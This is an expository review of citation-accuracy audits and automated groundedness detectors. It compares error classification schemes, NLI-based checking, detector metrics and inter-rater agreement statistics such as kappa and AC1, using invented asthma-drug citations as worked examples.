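# What citation accuracy studies teach about automated groundedness checking

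## Two ways of checking whether a source supports a claim

Since the 1980s, researchers have carried out citation audits, in which they sample citations from published papers, open each cited source, and record whether it supports the statement that cites it. Most audits come from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 of these medical audits, covering about 32,000 quotations, and found that 16.9% of the quotations were wrong in some way.

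That is about one in six, and catching them by hand is slow. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) reports that an article cites about 45 others on average. A checker has to know each of those well enough to judge how the article uses it. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) notes that peer reviewers rarely have the time.

Computer scientists came to almost the same task because language models write summaries and answers from documents they are given, and the results do not always match those documents. A groundedness detector is a program that scores whether a source supports a claim. Many detectors are based on natural language inference (NLI), an older task in language research with its own definitions and labels. Some developers now prompt a large language model, called an LLM judge, to give the verdict instead of using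 a specialised model.

### How an audit works

Auditors choose journals, then articles, then citations within them, but they rarely choose the journals at random. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, sorted 15 medical audits by design and found only one that used randomly chosen journals. The other auditors picked journals that they hoped would represent the field. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, examined 250 random citations, which Times Higher Education reported were spread evenly over five leading journals, including *Science* and *Nature*. Few audits are much bigger. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, reviewed 23 audits, of which 19 covered fewer than 400 citations.

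Careful auditors count citations in the text rather than entries in the reference list, because an author may cite one work for several statements and get one right and another wrong. In the studies where Baethge and Jergas could find the figure, authors cited each work 1.56 times on average.

For each citation, the auditor first identifies the citing claim, which is what the citation is meant to support. This is often only part of a sentence. In *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Abernethy (2024) describe a statement with data from South China, Greenland and Svalbard, whose author cited one reference for South China only. Marking that citation wrong for having nothing on Greenland would be unfair. The auditor then finds the part of the source that bears on the claim (the evidence passage), compares the two and records a verdict.

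Sarol and colleagues made each of these steps explicit. They gave their annotators, who were life sciences students, a paragraph with one citation marker highlighted and the full text of the cited article. The annotators marked the words in the paragraph that discussed the article, then marked up to five evidence segments in the article, and then chose a label for the citation. They did this for 3,063 citations of 100 biomedical articles.

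Smaller audits can be done by hand in a table. For *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature*, an audit about folic acid fortification, two researchers copied out 50 texts that cited the same article and noted any disagreements with it. Both graded every text, and they went back over the inaccurate ones to classify the errors.

Auditors usually either grade a citation as fully, partly or not at all substantiated, or sort the errors into major and minor. In nearly all audits the researchers do the judging themselves. Wakeling and colleagues instead asked 2,648 corresponding authors to judge a real citation of their own work. These authors know the source, but they may be touchy about how others describe their work. Baethge and Jergas concede that there is no gold standard and that checking a citation always involves personal judgement, but they add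 that double-checking a quotation is often straightforward in practice. In most of the audits they pooled, two people rated the citations independently.

### Wrong content and wrong reference entries

Auditors call it a quotation error when a cited source does not support the statement as made. The name is a little misleading, because the statement can also be a paraphrase or a bare figure. Zhang and Abernethy list "content errors", "inaccurate citations" and "miscitations" as other names for the same thing.

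In this literature, a citation error is a fault in the reference entry, such as a misspelled author name, a wrong year or a wrong page. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, report that an audit by De Lacey and co-workers, which they call probably the first, already counted errors of content separately from formal ones. The two can overlap. If an author's reference numbers are off by one, every entry in the list may be correct while each statement points to the wrong paper, and an auditor who checks a single statement will see a quotation error.

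The two kinds of error also call for different tools. RefVerifier, the software that Mocan and colleagues built for peer reviewers, looks up a reference's authors, title, year and venue in scholarly databases and flags the entry as suspicious if they do not match the records. This can expose a reference that a language model has invented, but a person or a program has to read the cited paper to catch an author citing a real, correctly listed paper for something it does not contain.

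### Five claims about one source

Suppose that a journal article contains this finding: in 212 adults with mild asthma, drug X was associated with fewer night wakings at 12 weeks. Five other authors cite the article, each for a different claim. (Drug, article and authors are all made up.)

| Name | Citing claim | Change from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful claim | In adults with mild asthma, drug X was associated with fewer night wakings at 12 weeks. | None that matters; the number of patients is missing |
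| Unrelated claim | House dust mites are a common trigger of eczema in children. | Another subject altogether |
| Two-part claim | In adults with mild asthma, drug X was associated with fewer night wakings at 12 weeks and with fewer hospital admissions. | The article has nothing on admissions |
| Widened claim | In patients with asthma, drug X was associated with fewer night wakings at 12 weeks. | All asthma patients instead of adults with mild asthma |
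| Causal claim | In adults with mild asthma, drug X reduced night wakings at 12 weeks. | An association has become an effect |

The widened claim and the causal claim are awkward because they look almost identical to the finding. Both are distortions, meaning that the source addresses the matter but the claim changes the finding's scope or strength. Real distortions can be just as slight. Mogull reproduces a case in which an author reported no association between serum retinol (vitamin A in the blood) and later cancer. The cited study had found no association with *breast* cancer.

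### Groundedness and truth

A text is grounded if the source supplied for it supports it, whether or not the text is true. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the documentation for a commercial detector, a customer asks a chatbot for the current interest rate. The chatbot answers 5%, but the source document gives 4.5% as of July 2024, so the detector should flag the answer. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the answer is true but still ungrounded. Microsoft leaves this problem to its users, advising them to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

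The same holds for the asthma claims. If a large trial later shows that drug X helps every kind of asthma patient, the widened claim will be true, but the article on 212 adults still won't support it. If a data entry error made that article's finding false, the faithful claim would be false too, but still grounded in the article.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Let *s* be a sentence that a reader can understand by itself once the date is known, and let *P* be one or more passages from a source. Then *s* is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The passage need not state *s* explicitly. For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, a hearer can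 work out by subtraction that he was 25 at the time. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether *s* is true, which they argue would also require measuring the quality of the source.

Citation auditors follow the same rule, though they seldom state it. Mocan and colleagues explain that the auditor checks whether the source the author chose substantiates the claim, "regardless of external consensus". In fact-checking, by contrast, the checker may look for evidence anywhere.

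Recent instructions to LLM judges include stricter and looser versions of the rule. *Dr.Credit* (2026), on crediting the steps of AI research agents, includes a prompt that forbids outside knowledge and has the judge split each claim into its factual parts. One example pairs a two-part claim, that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, with a source that covers only the launch. *WinSyn* (2026), on testing question-answering systems for businesses, has a prompt that defines faithfulness as grounding in the retrieved text, not factual correctness. Yet the prompt also tells the judge to mark common knowledge as supported, even if the retrieved text doesn't contain it. That may be sensible for a business chatbot, but a citation auditor could not pass a claim just because it is true.

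### Natural language inference

In NLI a person or a program reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the second stands to the first. The three usual labels are easiest to grasp from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave to some 2,500 online workers. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions offered these models:

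- Entailment, a caption that is definitely true: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral, a caption that might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction, a caption that is definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The resulting corpus had about 570,000 labelled pairs. Two years later, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) added 433,000 more from ten kinds of speech and writing, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. It defines entailment a little more formally, as a case where the hypothesis is "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true". The relation runs one way. "There are dogs in a field" entails "there are animals outdoors", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first, because the animals might be cows.

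This is everyday inference rather than formal logic, since the workers could use the caption and whatever they knew about the world. Contradiction requires assuming that both texts describe the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and another that reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but both can be true if there were two. They dealt with this by tying both sentences to one photo. A citation similarly ties a claim to its source, at least when the citing author is reporting what one particular study found.

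People treat citation checking as an NLI problem, with the source as the premise and the citing claim as the hypothesis. If the source entails the claim, the citation is sound. The finding about drug X entails the faithful claim, and it would contradict a claim that the drug was associated with *more* night wakings. Microsoft fine-tuned the language model behind its detector for NLI, so that it classifies claims as entailed by a source document, refuted by it, or neutral. Citation research took this approach from fact-checking. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of automating the audit to a 2018 proposal by Kilicoglu. The idea went unrealised until Sarol and colleagues adopted the two stages used in fact-checking, retrieving evidence and then classifying the claim against it.

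The fit is imperfect. A premise in the corpus of Williams and colleagues averages 22 words, while a scientific article has thousands, so someone has to find the right few sentences before any inference can start. The labels are also a difficulty, since Sarol and colleagues had given their annotators eight and had to merge them into three before they could train their model.

### Scoring a detector

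To find out how good a detector is, researchers run it on citations that people have already judged and count the four possible outcomes. Here are invented counts for 100 citations, 20 of them wrong:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound citation | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of flags that are errors, here 12 of 24, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of sound citations that the detector flags, here 12 of 80, or 15%. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 12 false alarms. Precision matters to an editor with a list of flags, while an author whose citations were sound cares about the false positive rate.

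F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the wrong citations, this gives an F1 of 0.55. The same calculation with sound citations as the ones to find gives a precision of 68 out of 76, a recall of 68 out of 80, and an F1 of 0.87. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, here 0.71, so each class counts equally regardless of size.

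Macro-F1 is useful because accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, can be high even for a detector that checks nothing. The detector in the table gets 80 of 100 verdicts right. A program that passed every citation without reading it would also get 80 right, but its F1 for wrong citations would be zero and its macro-F1 only 0.44. He and colleagues chose macro-F1 as their main measure because most citations in their data are accurate. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for citation checking, recommends reporting micro-F1 as well. Micro-F1 pools all the verdicts before computing a single score, so common classes weigh more, and on that benchmark the two measures rank the models differently.

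None of these figures shows which kinds of error a detector catches. The 12 errors it flagged in the table might all resemble the unrelated claim, and the 8 it missed might all resemble the widened claim or the causal claim. Recall would be 60% whichever kinds it caught, but an auditor would think very differently of a detector that flags only citations to unrelated papers. So we have to examine each kind of error separately to see where auditors and detectors agree on what counts as an error and where the detectors fall short.

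## Defining the errors: how citation audits classify them

In their 1985 audit of 300 references in medical journals, De Lacey and colleagues used four grades: precisely correct, trivial error, slightly misleading and seriously misrepresenting. Baethge and Jergas repeat two of their examples. In one, a plainly serious error, a paper claimed that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a chronic memory disorder, but cited a source that never mentions the syndrome. In the other, a slip most readers would forgive, a paper referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

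These grades measure how badly the reader is misled. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* reproduces a definition of the milder errors as those not serious enough "to destroy or fundamentally to alter the meaning of the source". But the harm also depends on what the citing author does with the source. Writing 42 patients instead of 40 hardly matters in a passing remark, but it would matter if the author used that number to compute a death rate.

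### Major and minor errors

Most later auditors have used just two grades, major and minor, though Baethge and Jergas note that neither has a universally agreed definition. Luo and colleagues, who audited foot and ankle surgery journals in 2013, give one of the clearer definitions. They call an error major if the source contradicts the claim, fails to substantiate it or is irrelevant to it. Their minor errors, as Wakeling and colleagues summarise them, are misquoted numbers, indirect references, oversimplifications and conclusions that the cited article did not reach.

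Severity here depends on how the two texts relate, which an auditor can judge without guessing at the effect on readers. Mogull collects a real case of each type of major error:

- Failure to substantiate: the authors of an anatomy paper described the shapes of a heart muscle "according to Victor's classification" for the left ventricle. The cited article has no such classification, and it deals with the right ventricle.
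- Irrelevance: an author cited an article by Lowe for the claim that drinking alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer. Lowe's article is about treatment and contains nothing on causes.
- Contradiction: the authors of a study wrote that average blood levels in their human subjects were below those usually associated with kidney failure. They cited a study of lead poisoning in rats, in which the kidney damage persisted after blood lead had fallen to normal.

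The rat study could arguably go under irrelevance, since it isn't about people, but the error would be major either way.

The minor errors are harder to accept as a group. Under Mogull's criteria, they include trivial inaccuracies, but also oversimplifications, generalisations and conclusions that the source's authors were unwilling to draw. Turning "no association with breast cancer" into "no association with cancer" was therefore a minor error, just like miscounting the abscess patients. Calling the first error minor seems lenient, because it would lead a reader interested in lung cancer to believe in a finding that the cited study never made.

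### Second-hand, ambiguous and uncheckable citations

An author who takes a disease's incidence from a review article, instead of from the study that measured it, is using a secondary quotation. Many auditors count this as an error even if the figure is correct. Baethge and Jergas give three reasons, of which only the last concerns accuracy: readers do not find the claim in its original form, the reviewers get the credit that the original researchers deserve, and secondary quotations are themselves often wrong.

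Mogull separates "source errors" from "content errors". Of the 15 audits in Mogull's main analysis, four counted secondary quotations as quotation errors, four reported them separately and seven did not report them. The choice affects the totals. *Citation Inaccuracies in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Nakken, Aquilino and colleagues, 2026) checked all 229 references in one issue of a leading orthopaedics journal and judged 27.5% of them improper. The figure falls to 20.1% if we don't count the 17 references that were second-hand but accurate as improper.

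Ecologists and geographers call this fault an empty citation. Todd and colleagues in marine ecology and Haussmann and colleagues in physical geography sorted citations into four classes: clear support, no support, ambiguous and empty. A citation is ambiguous if its connection to the statement is unclear, and empty if the source supports the statement only by citing other work. More than half of the errors that Todd and colleagues found were empty citations.

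The ambiguous class makes errors hard to total. Todd and colleagues called their paper *One in four citations in marine biology papers is inappropriate*, yet Wakeling and colleagues give its quotation error rate as 13.6%. The lower figure probably leaves out the ambiguous citations. Similarly, in the geography audit, about 81% of the 120 citations had clear support and about 10% count as errors, which leaves about 9% in between.

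Smith and Cumberledge graded their 250 citations by how far the source substantiates the statement. Zhang and Abernethy, who later borrowed the grades, define three of them:

- Fully substantiated: the source substantiates the relevant part of the statement completely.
- Partially substantiated: the statement contains a minor error that does not defeat its purpose.
- Unsubstantiated: the source substantiates no part of the statement, because it contradicts the statement, is unrelated to it or simply doesn't contain it.

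Neither of the last two grades fits when a source fully supports half of a statement and does not cover the other half. "Unsubstantiated" is wrong because the source substantiates part of the statement, but lacking support for the other half is hardly a minor error.

Smith and Cumberledge also had a fourth grade, "impossible to substantiate", for statements that no outside source could back up. Cumberledge told Times Higher Education that some authors reduce their methods section to one sentence saying they used the same methods as another paper. The cited paper cannot show whether they followed those methods in every detail. This grade accounts for 12.9% of the citations in the audit, against 8.5% unsubstantiated and 3.6% partially substantiated. So about half of the audit's 25% error rate comes from citations where the auditors did not find a misreported source.

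### Eight labels for 3,063 biomedical citations

Sarol and colleagues needed finer labels than these because they wanted to train software on them. They picked 100 highly cited articles from an open-access collection, searching by disease and checking that the set included reviews as well as different kinds of primary study. Then they took a random selection of papers that cited one of these articles more than once, on the theory that repeated citation is a sign of importance. Their labels extend the scheme of Luo and colleagues. In order of priority, the seven error labels come out as follows, with the accurate citations at the end:

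| Label | Meaning | Severity | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONTRADICT | The claim contradicts a statement in the source | Major | 92 | 3.0% |
| NOT_SUBSTANTIATE | The source is relevant but fails to substantiate all statements made | Major | 243 | 7.9% |
| IRRELEVANT | The source has no information relevant to the citation | Major | 217 | 7.1% |
| OVERSIMPLIFY | The claim oversimplifies or overgeneralises the findings | Minor | 111 | 3.6% |
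| MISQUOTE | The claim gets numbers or percentages wrong | Minor | 38 | 1.2% |
| INDIRECT | The evidence passage itself cites other work for the information | Minor | 82 | 2.7% |
| ETIQUETTE | It is unclear what the author is citing from the source | Minor | 417 | 13.6% |
| ACCURATE | The claim is consistent with an evidence passage | None | 1,863 | 60.8% |

Each citation gets one label. If several errors apply, the label is for the most serious one, so a citation that is both NOT_SUBSTANTIATE and INDIRECT counts only as NOT_SUBSTANTIATE. The counts for less serious errors are therefore minimums, and the corpus may well contain more than 82 second-hand citations.

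Of these citations, 39% have errors, but only 3.0% contradict their source outright. The largest error class by far is ETIQUETTE, a label Sarol and colleagues added, which covers 13.6% of all citations and more than a third of the errors. A typical case is a sentence that ends in a cluster such as references 2 to 5, with no sign of which reference supports what. Nobody can tell in such a case whether the source supports the statement. Sarol and colleagues suspect that some of the writers are padding their reference lists. The error rate falls to 25.6% without ETIQUETTE, and to 22.9% without both ETIQUETTE and INDIRECT.

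The annotators also marked no evidence passage for citations labelled ETIQUETTE or IRRELEVANT, because there was none or none was clear. These two labels cover 634 of the 1,200 errors, so more than half of the errors in the corpus have no marked passage to compare with the claim.

MISQUOTE is surprisingly rare, given how easy it is to miscopy a number. One reason may be that Sarol and colleagues excluded citations whose evidence was in a table, figure or supplement, where scientists put their numbers. They describe such citations as fairly common.

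The label I'd trust least to mean the same thing to everyone is NOT_SUBSTANTIATE.

 

"Fails to substantiate all statements" could mean that the source backs none of the statements or only some of them. On the second reading, a claim that the source only partly supports is a major error. Sarol and colleagues describe NOT_SUBSTANTIATE and OVERSIMPLIFY as related categories that differ in severity, and acknowledge that telling them apart is partly subjective.

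### Six labels with a different idea of what is serious

He and colleagues started from this scheme and changed it for 1,444 citations in library and information science. They also give each citation one label, the highest on the list that applies:

1. Unrelated (major): the source is on another topic and neither supports nor refutes the claim.
2. Peripheral (major): the source is on a related topic but does not state or discuss what the claim asserts.
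3. Misreported (major): the source discusses it, but the author reports specific values or interpretations inaccurately.
4. Contradicted (major): the source explicitly states the opposite.
5. Partially Supported (minor): the claim has some basis in the source but goes beyond it.
6. Accurate: the claim reflects the source with no deviation in scope or strength.

The "peripheral" category is a useful addition because it covers the common mistake of citing a paper on the right topic for something it doesn't contain. Not every scheme has a place for this mistake. Wakeling and colleagues, for example, asked authors whether their article fully supports, partially supports, contradicts or is unrelated to the statement citing it. None of these answers fits well when the article is on the topic but lacks the claim.

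Partially Supported is much broader. It covers over-generalisation, extrapolation beyond the source's scope and overstated strength, provided that the source clearly supports at least one proposition in the claim. The label therefore groups claims that are partly unsupported with claims whose every part has a counterpart in the source that the author has stretched. The scheme by He and colleagues has no labels for second-hand or ambiguous citations, so a correct fact from a review article can pass as Accurate.

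### Sorting by what went wrong

A few auditors classify errors less by severity than by what the citing author did to the source. Pavlovic and colleagues (2021), who checked 7,438 citations of 27 biomedical articles, distinguish findings that are absent from the source from findings that the citing author misinterpreted, and make the same distinction for numbers. They also have classes for wrongly cited methods, wrong context and findings that come from another source.

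Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BibAgent*, a system of language model agents for checking citations, propose five categories, each with a question for the checker:

- Attribution and traceability: can a reader find the right source and author from the reference?
- Citation validity: is the source itself unfit to serve as evidence, for instance because a journal has retracted it or because it is second-hand?
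- Content misrepresentation: does the source, read in context, actually contain what the author claims?
- Scope extrapolation: does the author apply a valid conclusion to people, settings or tasks that the study did not cover?
- Evidence characterisation: do the study's design and statistics justify the strength of the claim?

This scheme finally has separate labels for widening the population and inflating a causal claim. Li and colleagues report that its categories covered all 6,350 errors in their benchmark without an "other" class. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had a language model generate five errors per category for each source. Their earlier review of hundreds of real miscitations, which they used to draw up the categories, is better evidence for the scheme.

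### The schemes side by side

The table below sorts each scheme's labels by what is wrong with the citation. A claim is unsupported if the source contains none of it, and partially supported if the source contains only some of it. Contradictions go under distortion because the source addresses the matter but the citing author has reversed its meaning. Sourcing faults are problems with where a citation points or what it is for, and can occur even if the claim is correct. A label appears twice if it covers two kinds of fault.

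| Scheme | Unsupported | Partially supported | Distorted | Sourcing fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Lacey and colleagues | Seriously misrepresenting | No separate grade | Trivial, slightly misleading or seriously misrepresenting | Counted separately |
| Luo and colleagues | Failed to substantiate, irrelevant (major) | No separate label | Contradicted (major); misquoted number, oversimplification, conclusion not reached (minor) | Indirect reference (minor) |
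| Todd, Haussmann and their colleagues | No support | Ambiguous | Ambiguous or no support | Empty |
| Smith and Cumberledge | Unsubstantiated | Partially substantiated | Partially substantiated; unsubstantiated if contradicted | Impossible to substantiate |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Nonexistent findings or numbers | No separate label | Wrong interpretation, method, numbers or context | Findings from another source |
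| Sarol and colleagues | IRRELEVANT, NOT_SUBSTANTIATE (major) | NOT_SUBSTANTIATE (major) | CONTRADICT (major); OVERSIMPLIFY, MISQUOTE (minor) | INDIRECT, ETIQUETTE (minor) |
| He and colleagues | Unrelated, Peripheral (major) | Partially Supported (minor) | Misreported, Contradicted (major); Partially Supported (minor) | None |
| Nakken and colleagues | Fact not present (major) | No separate class | Contradictory conclusion (major); inaccurate statistics or population (either) | Secondary reference, accurate or inaccurate |
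| Li and colleagues | Content misrepresentation | No separate category | Content misrepresentation, scope extrapolation, evidence characterisation | Citation validity, attribution and traceability |
| The asthma claims | Unrelated claim | Two-part claim | Widened claim, causal claim | None of the five |

The faithful claim passes under every scheme, and the unrelated claim about dust mites and eczema fails under all of them. The other three claims are less straightforward to classify.

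The two-part claim adds an assertion about fewer hospital admissions to the real finding about night wakings. Sarol and colleagues would probably label it NOT_SUBSTANTIATE, a major error, while He and colleagues would label it Partially Supported, a minor one. Zhang and Abernethy might not count it as an error. They graded only 14 of their 250 citations as partially substantiated, and in a second analysis they merged these with the fully substantiated ones, partly because they considered the partial grade relatively unimportant in practice.

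Sarol et al. and He et al. both class the widened claim, about all asthma patients instead of adults with mild asthma, as a minor error. He et al. also class the causal claim as minor, as a case of overstated strength. Sarol et al. have no label that mentions strength, and OVERSIMPLIFY is probably the nearest. But a "minor" label is a poor guide to how much a distortion matters, since a doctor deciding whether to prescribe drug X would care a great deal whether it *reduced* night wakings or was merely associated with fewer of them.

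The schemes disagree most clearly about wrong numbers. Writing "42 patients" for 42 abscesses in 40 patients is a minor error under the schemes of Luo, Mogull and Sarol, but He and colleagues' definition of Misreported makes any inaccurately reported value major. Nakken and colleagues call a wrong statistic or population minor if it is an oversimplification, an overgeneralisation or a trivial inaccuracy, and major if the source then fails to substantiate the claim or contradicts it. In their sample, 22 such errors were minor and one was major. Counting every MISQUOTE as major would raise the share of major errors in Sarol and colleagues' totals only from 18.0% to 19.3%, but the choice would matter far more in an audit of papers that report many dosages.

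### What to settle before labelling

Much of this disagreement comes from choices a checker has to make before opening the source, including whether to split a claim into parts. Splitting the two-part claim about drug X gives one accurate claim and one unsupported claim, which is a major error, while keeping it whole gives a single partially supported claim, which may be a minor error. He and colleagues keep such claims whole. They remove whatever the citation is not meant to support, then join the remaining propositions with "and" in one sentence.

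It can be unclear what kind of source would support even a short claim. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* gives the example of a sentence saying that psychiatrists have long debated some question, followed by references. Strictly, the author should cite a source that reports a long debate. Jergas and Baethge accepted references that were simply examples of the debate, and they concluded that most other auditors did the same. A checker who applies the strict reading will find many more errors in the same papers.

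The checker also has to decide whether a citation can have more than one label. In five audits that Baethge and Jergas could compare, faulty quotations contained an average of 1.15 errors each, but many auditors recorded only the first error they found. If a citation can have only one label, the order of priority determines which error is counted. Suppose an author takes a finding from a review and also reverses it. Sarol and colleagues would record a contradiction, because it is the more serious error. Li and colleagues would record a validity error, because they check the status of the source before its content and stop at the first failure. Someone comparing the two sets of counts could wrongly conclude that one group of authors misreads its sources and the other relies too much on reviews.

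Finally, an audit can classify errors by severity or by mechanism. He and colleagues annotated citations with six labels but trained their classifiers on only three (accurate, minor and major), arguing that the finer distinctions were not essential for deciding whether a citation is wrong and how badly. Sarol and colleagues also merged their labels, but they think the finer ones could be more useful in practice, since an irrelevant citation may point to padding or even misconduct. A checker can record both, with one column for what the citing author changed and another for how much it matters. It has to judge severity separately, because errors with the same mechanism can differ in severity. In the orthopaedic audit, 22 minor errors and one major error fell under the same heading.

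## How well human checkers agree

Researchers score a detector against human labels, so if two careful people would label the same citation differently, some of the detector's apparent mistakes are differences of opinion or errors in the labels. To find out how common such disagreements are, researchers have two or more people judge the same citations independently and count how often their verdicts match.

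Raw agreement, the share of citations that two checkers judge the same way, can overstate how reliable the checkers are. Two checkers who each pass 95 of every 100 citations at random, without opening the sources, will agree on about 90% of them. Most researchers therefore report kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

### Kappa and AC1

The formula for kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

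Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. pₑ is calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more.

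Kappa behaves oddly when nearly all the items are of one kind. In both of these invented samples, two auditors judge 100 citations and agree on 90:

| | Balanced sample | Skewed sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say supported | 45 | 90 |
| Both say unsupported | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first says unsupported | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says unsupported | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
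| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the skewed sample, each auditor calls 95 citations supported and 5 unsupported. Chance agreement is therefore 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. This is slightly higher than the auditors' actual agreement of 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008 to avoid this collapse. It uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of citations that the raters call supported. When π is 0.95, the estimate is 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

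People often call the low kappa a paradox and report AC1 instead. But the two auditors in the skewed sample never agreed on a single error, and an AC1 of 0.89 gives no hint of that. Suppose both auditors flag the same share *p* of the citations. Then the share of one auditor's flags that the other confirms is

p + κ(1 − p)

This figure is 90% in the balanced sample and zero in the skewed one. AC1 is suitable for measuring whether two people usually give the same verdict, but kappa or the table of counts is better for seeing whether they find the same errors.

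*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tests whether language models notice that a legal citation points to the wrong case or page. Verma made the wrong citations by altering real ones. To check that they were wrong, three legal analysts with litigation experience judged citations from two datasets, including ten from each that all three judged. On the ten from legal briefs, all three agreed 80% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of −0.07 and an AC1 of 0.85.

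Those figures fit only one pattern of votes. The analysts were unanimous on eight citations, giving all eight the same verdict, and one analyst dissented on each of the other two. The shared verdict was probably "not on point", because Verma had altered at least seven of the ten citations. That skew is the opposite of the one in an ordinary audit, but it affects kappa in the same way. On the ten citations from court opinions, the analysts were unanimous nine times, their verdicts were more evenly mixed, and kappa was 0.86.

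Verma takes the high AC1 as a sign of genuine agreement. That may be right, but ten citations, nearly all of one kind, can't show whether the analysts can tell a sound citation from a wrong one. Comparing each analyst with the known answers is more useful, and Verma did this on about 23 citations per dataset. For the legal briefs, two analysts matched the answers on about 91% of the citations and the third on only 70%.

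### The figures from audits and corpora

Only seven of the 46 medical audits that Baethge and Jergas pooled report a kappa. Those kappas average 0.73 and range from 0.61 to 0.96. On a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement. The average may be slightly too high, because auditors with a poor kappa have less reason to publish it, and an audit with a single rater can't calculate one.

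Auditors in "substantial" agreement can still dispute many of the citations that either one flags as wrong. In an audit with the pooled error rate of 16.9% and a right-or-wrong verdict, a kappa of 0.73 means that two auditors agree on about 92% of citations but, by the formula above, each confirms only 78% of the other's flags.

Checkers agree much less about minor errors. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* found one audit, by Reddy and colleagues, that calculated kappa separately by severity, and its kappa for minor errors was 0.26. If two auditors each marked 8% of citations as minor errors, which is about the average rate, a kappa of 0.26 would mean that each agreed with about a third of the minor errors the other marked. This is only one audit, but its result fits the trouble that the classification schemes have with minor errors.

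The corpora for training and testing software vary even more:

| Source | Raters | Errors | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | Auditors in seven medical studies | Natural | Varied | 0.73 on average |
| Sarol and colleagues | Five life sciences students | Natural | Eight | 0.18, later 0.31 |
| He and colleagues | Three information science experts | Natural | Six | 0.75 |
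| *How Are Citations Wrong?* | Two annotators | Constructed | Ten | 0.76 and 0.63 |
| Verma | Three legal analysts | Constructed | Two | 0.86 and −0.07 |

The five annotators in the study by Sarol and colleagues first labelled the citations to the same ten articles, then worked in changing pairs on 20 more. Between these phases, kappa rose from 0.18 to 0.31 for the accuracy labels and from 0.20 to 0.37 for the choice of evidence sentences, which is still low. The annotators agreed much more closely on which sentences of the citing paper discussed the source, with a kappa of 0.96.

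Skew in the labels does not explain the kappa of 0.31. If the annotators used the eight labels about as often as they appear in the finished corpus, chance would produce 40% agreement, and a kappa of 0.31 would mean that they gave about 59% of citations the same label. The published labels are probably better, because the pairs reconciled their differences. For the remaining 70 articles, one annotator labelled the citations, a second reviewed and corrected the labels, and one person then went over the whole set. Because the second annotator worked from the first one's labels, most of the corpus has no independent measure of agreement.

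### Why the figures differ so much

The number of labels does not seem to explain much of the variation in agreement, even though eight labels offer more ways to disagree than two. In the only direct test, by He and colleagues, Fleiss' kappa was 0.748 with six labels and 0.752 after they merged these into three. Merging labels can only raise raw agreement, but it also raises chance agreement, and here the two effects nearly cancelled out. *How Are Citations Wrong?* used even more labels than Sarol's students had and still reported a much higher kappa.

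Agreement may depend more on what annotators have to judge than on how many labels they have. Sarol's annotators had to decide when a citation was unclear enough to be labelled ETIQUETTE, and people can easily differ on that. Sarol and colleagues also report that the annotators did not consistently put the more serious errors first. The annotators in He's study had a priority order too, but no label for ambiguous citations.

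Expertise may also affect agreement. Sarol's annotators were students, and the researchers think specialists in each article's topic would have agreed more, but hiring them wasn't feasible. The annotators in He's study were experts in the field they were labelling. Qualifications don't guarantee agreement, though. Verma's third analyst had the same kind of background as the other two but matched far fewer of the known answers.

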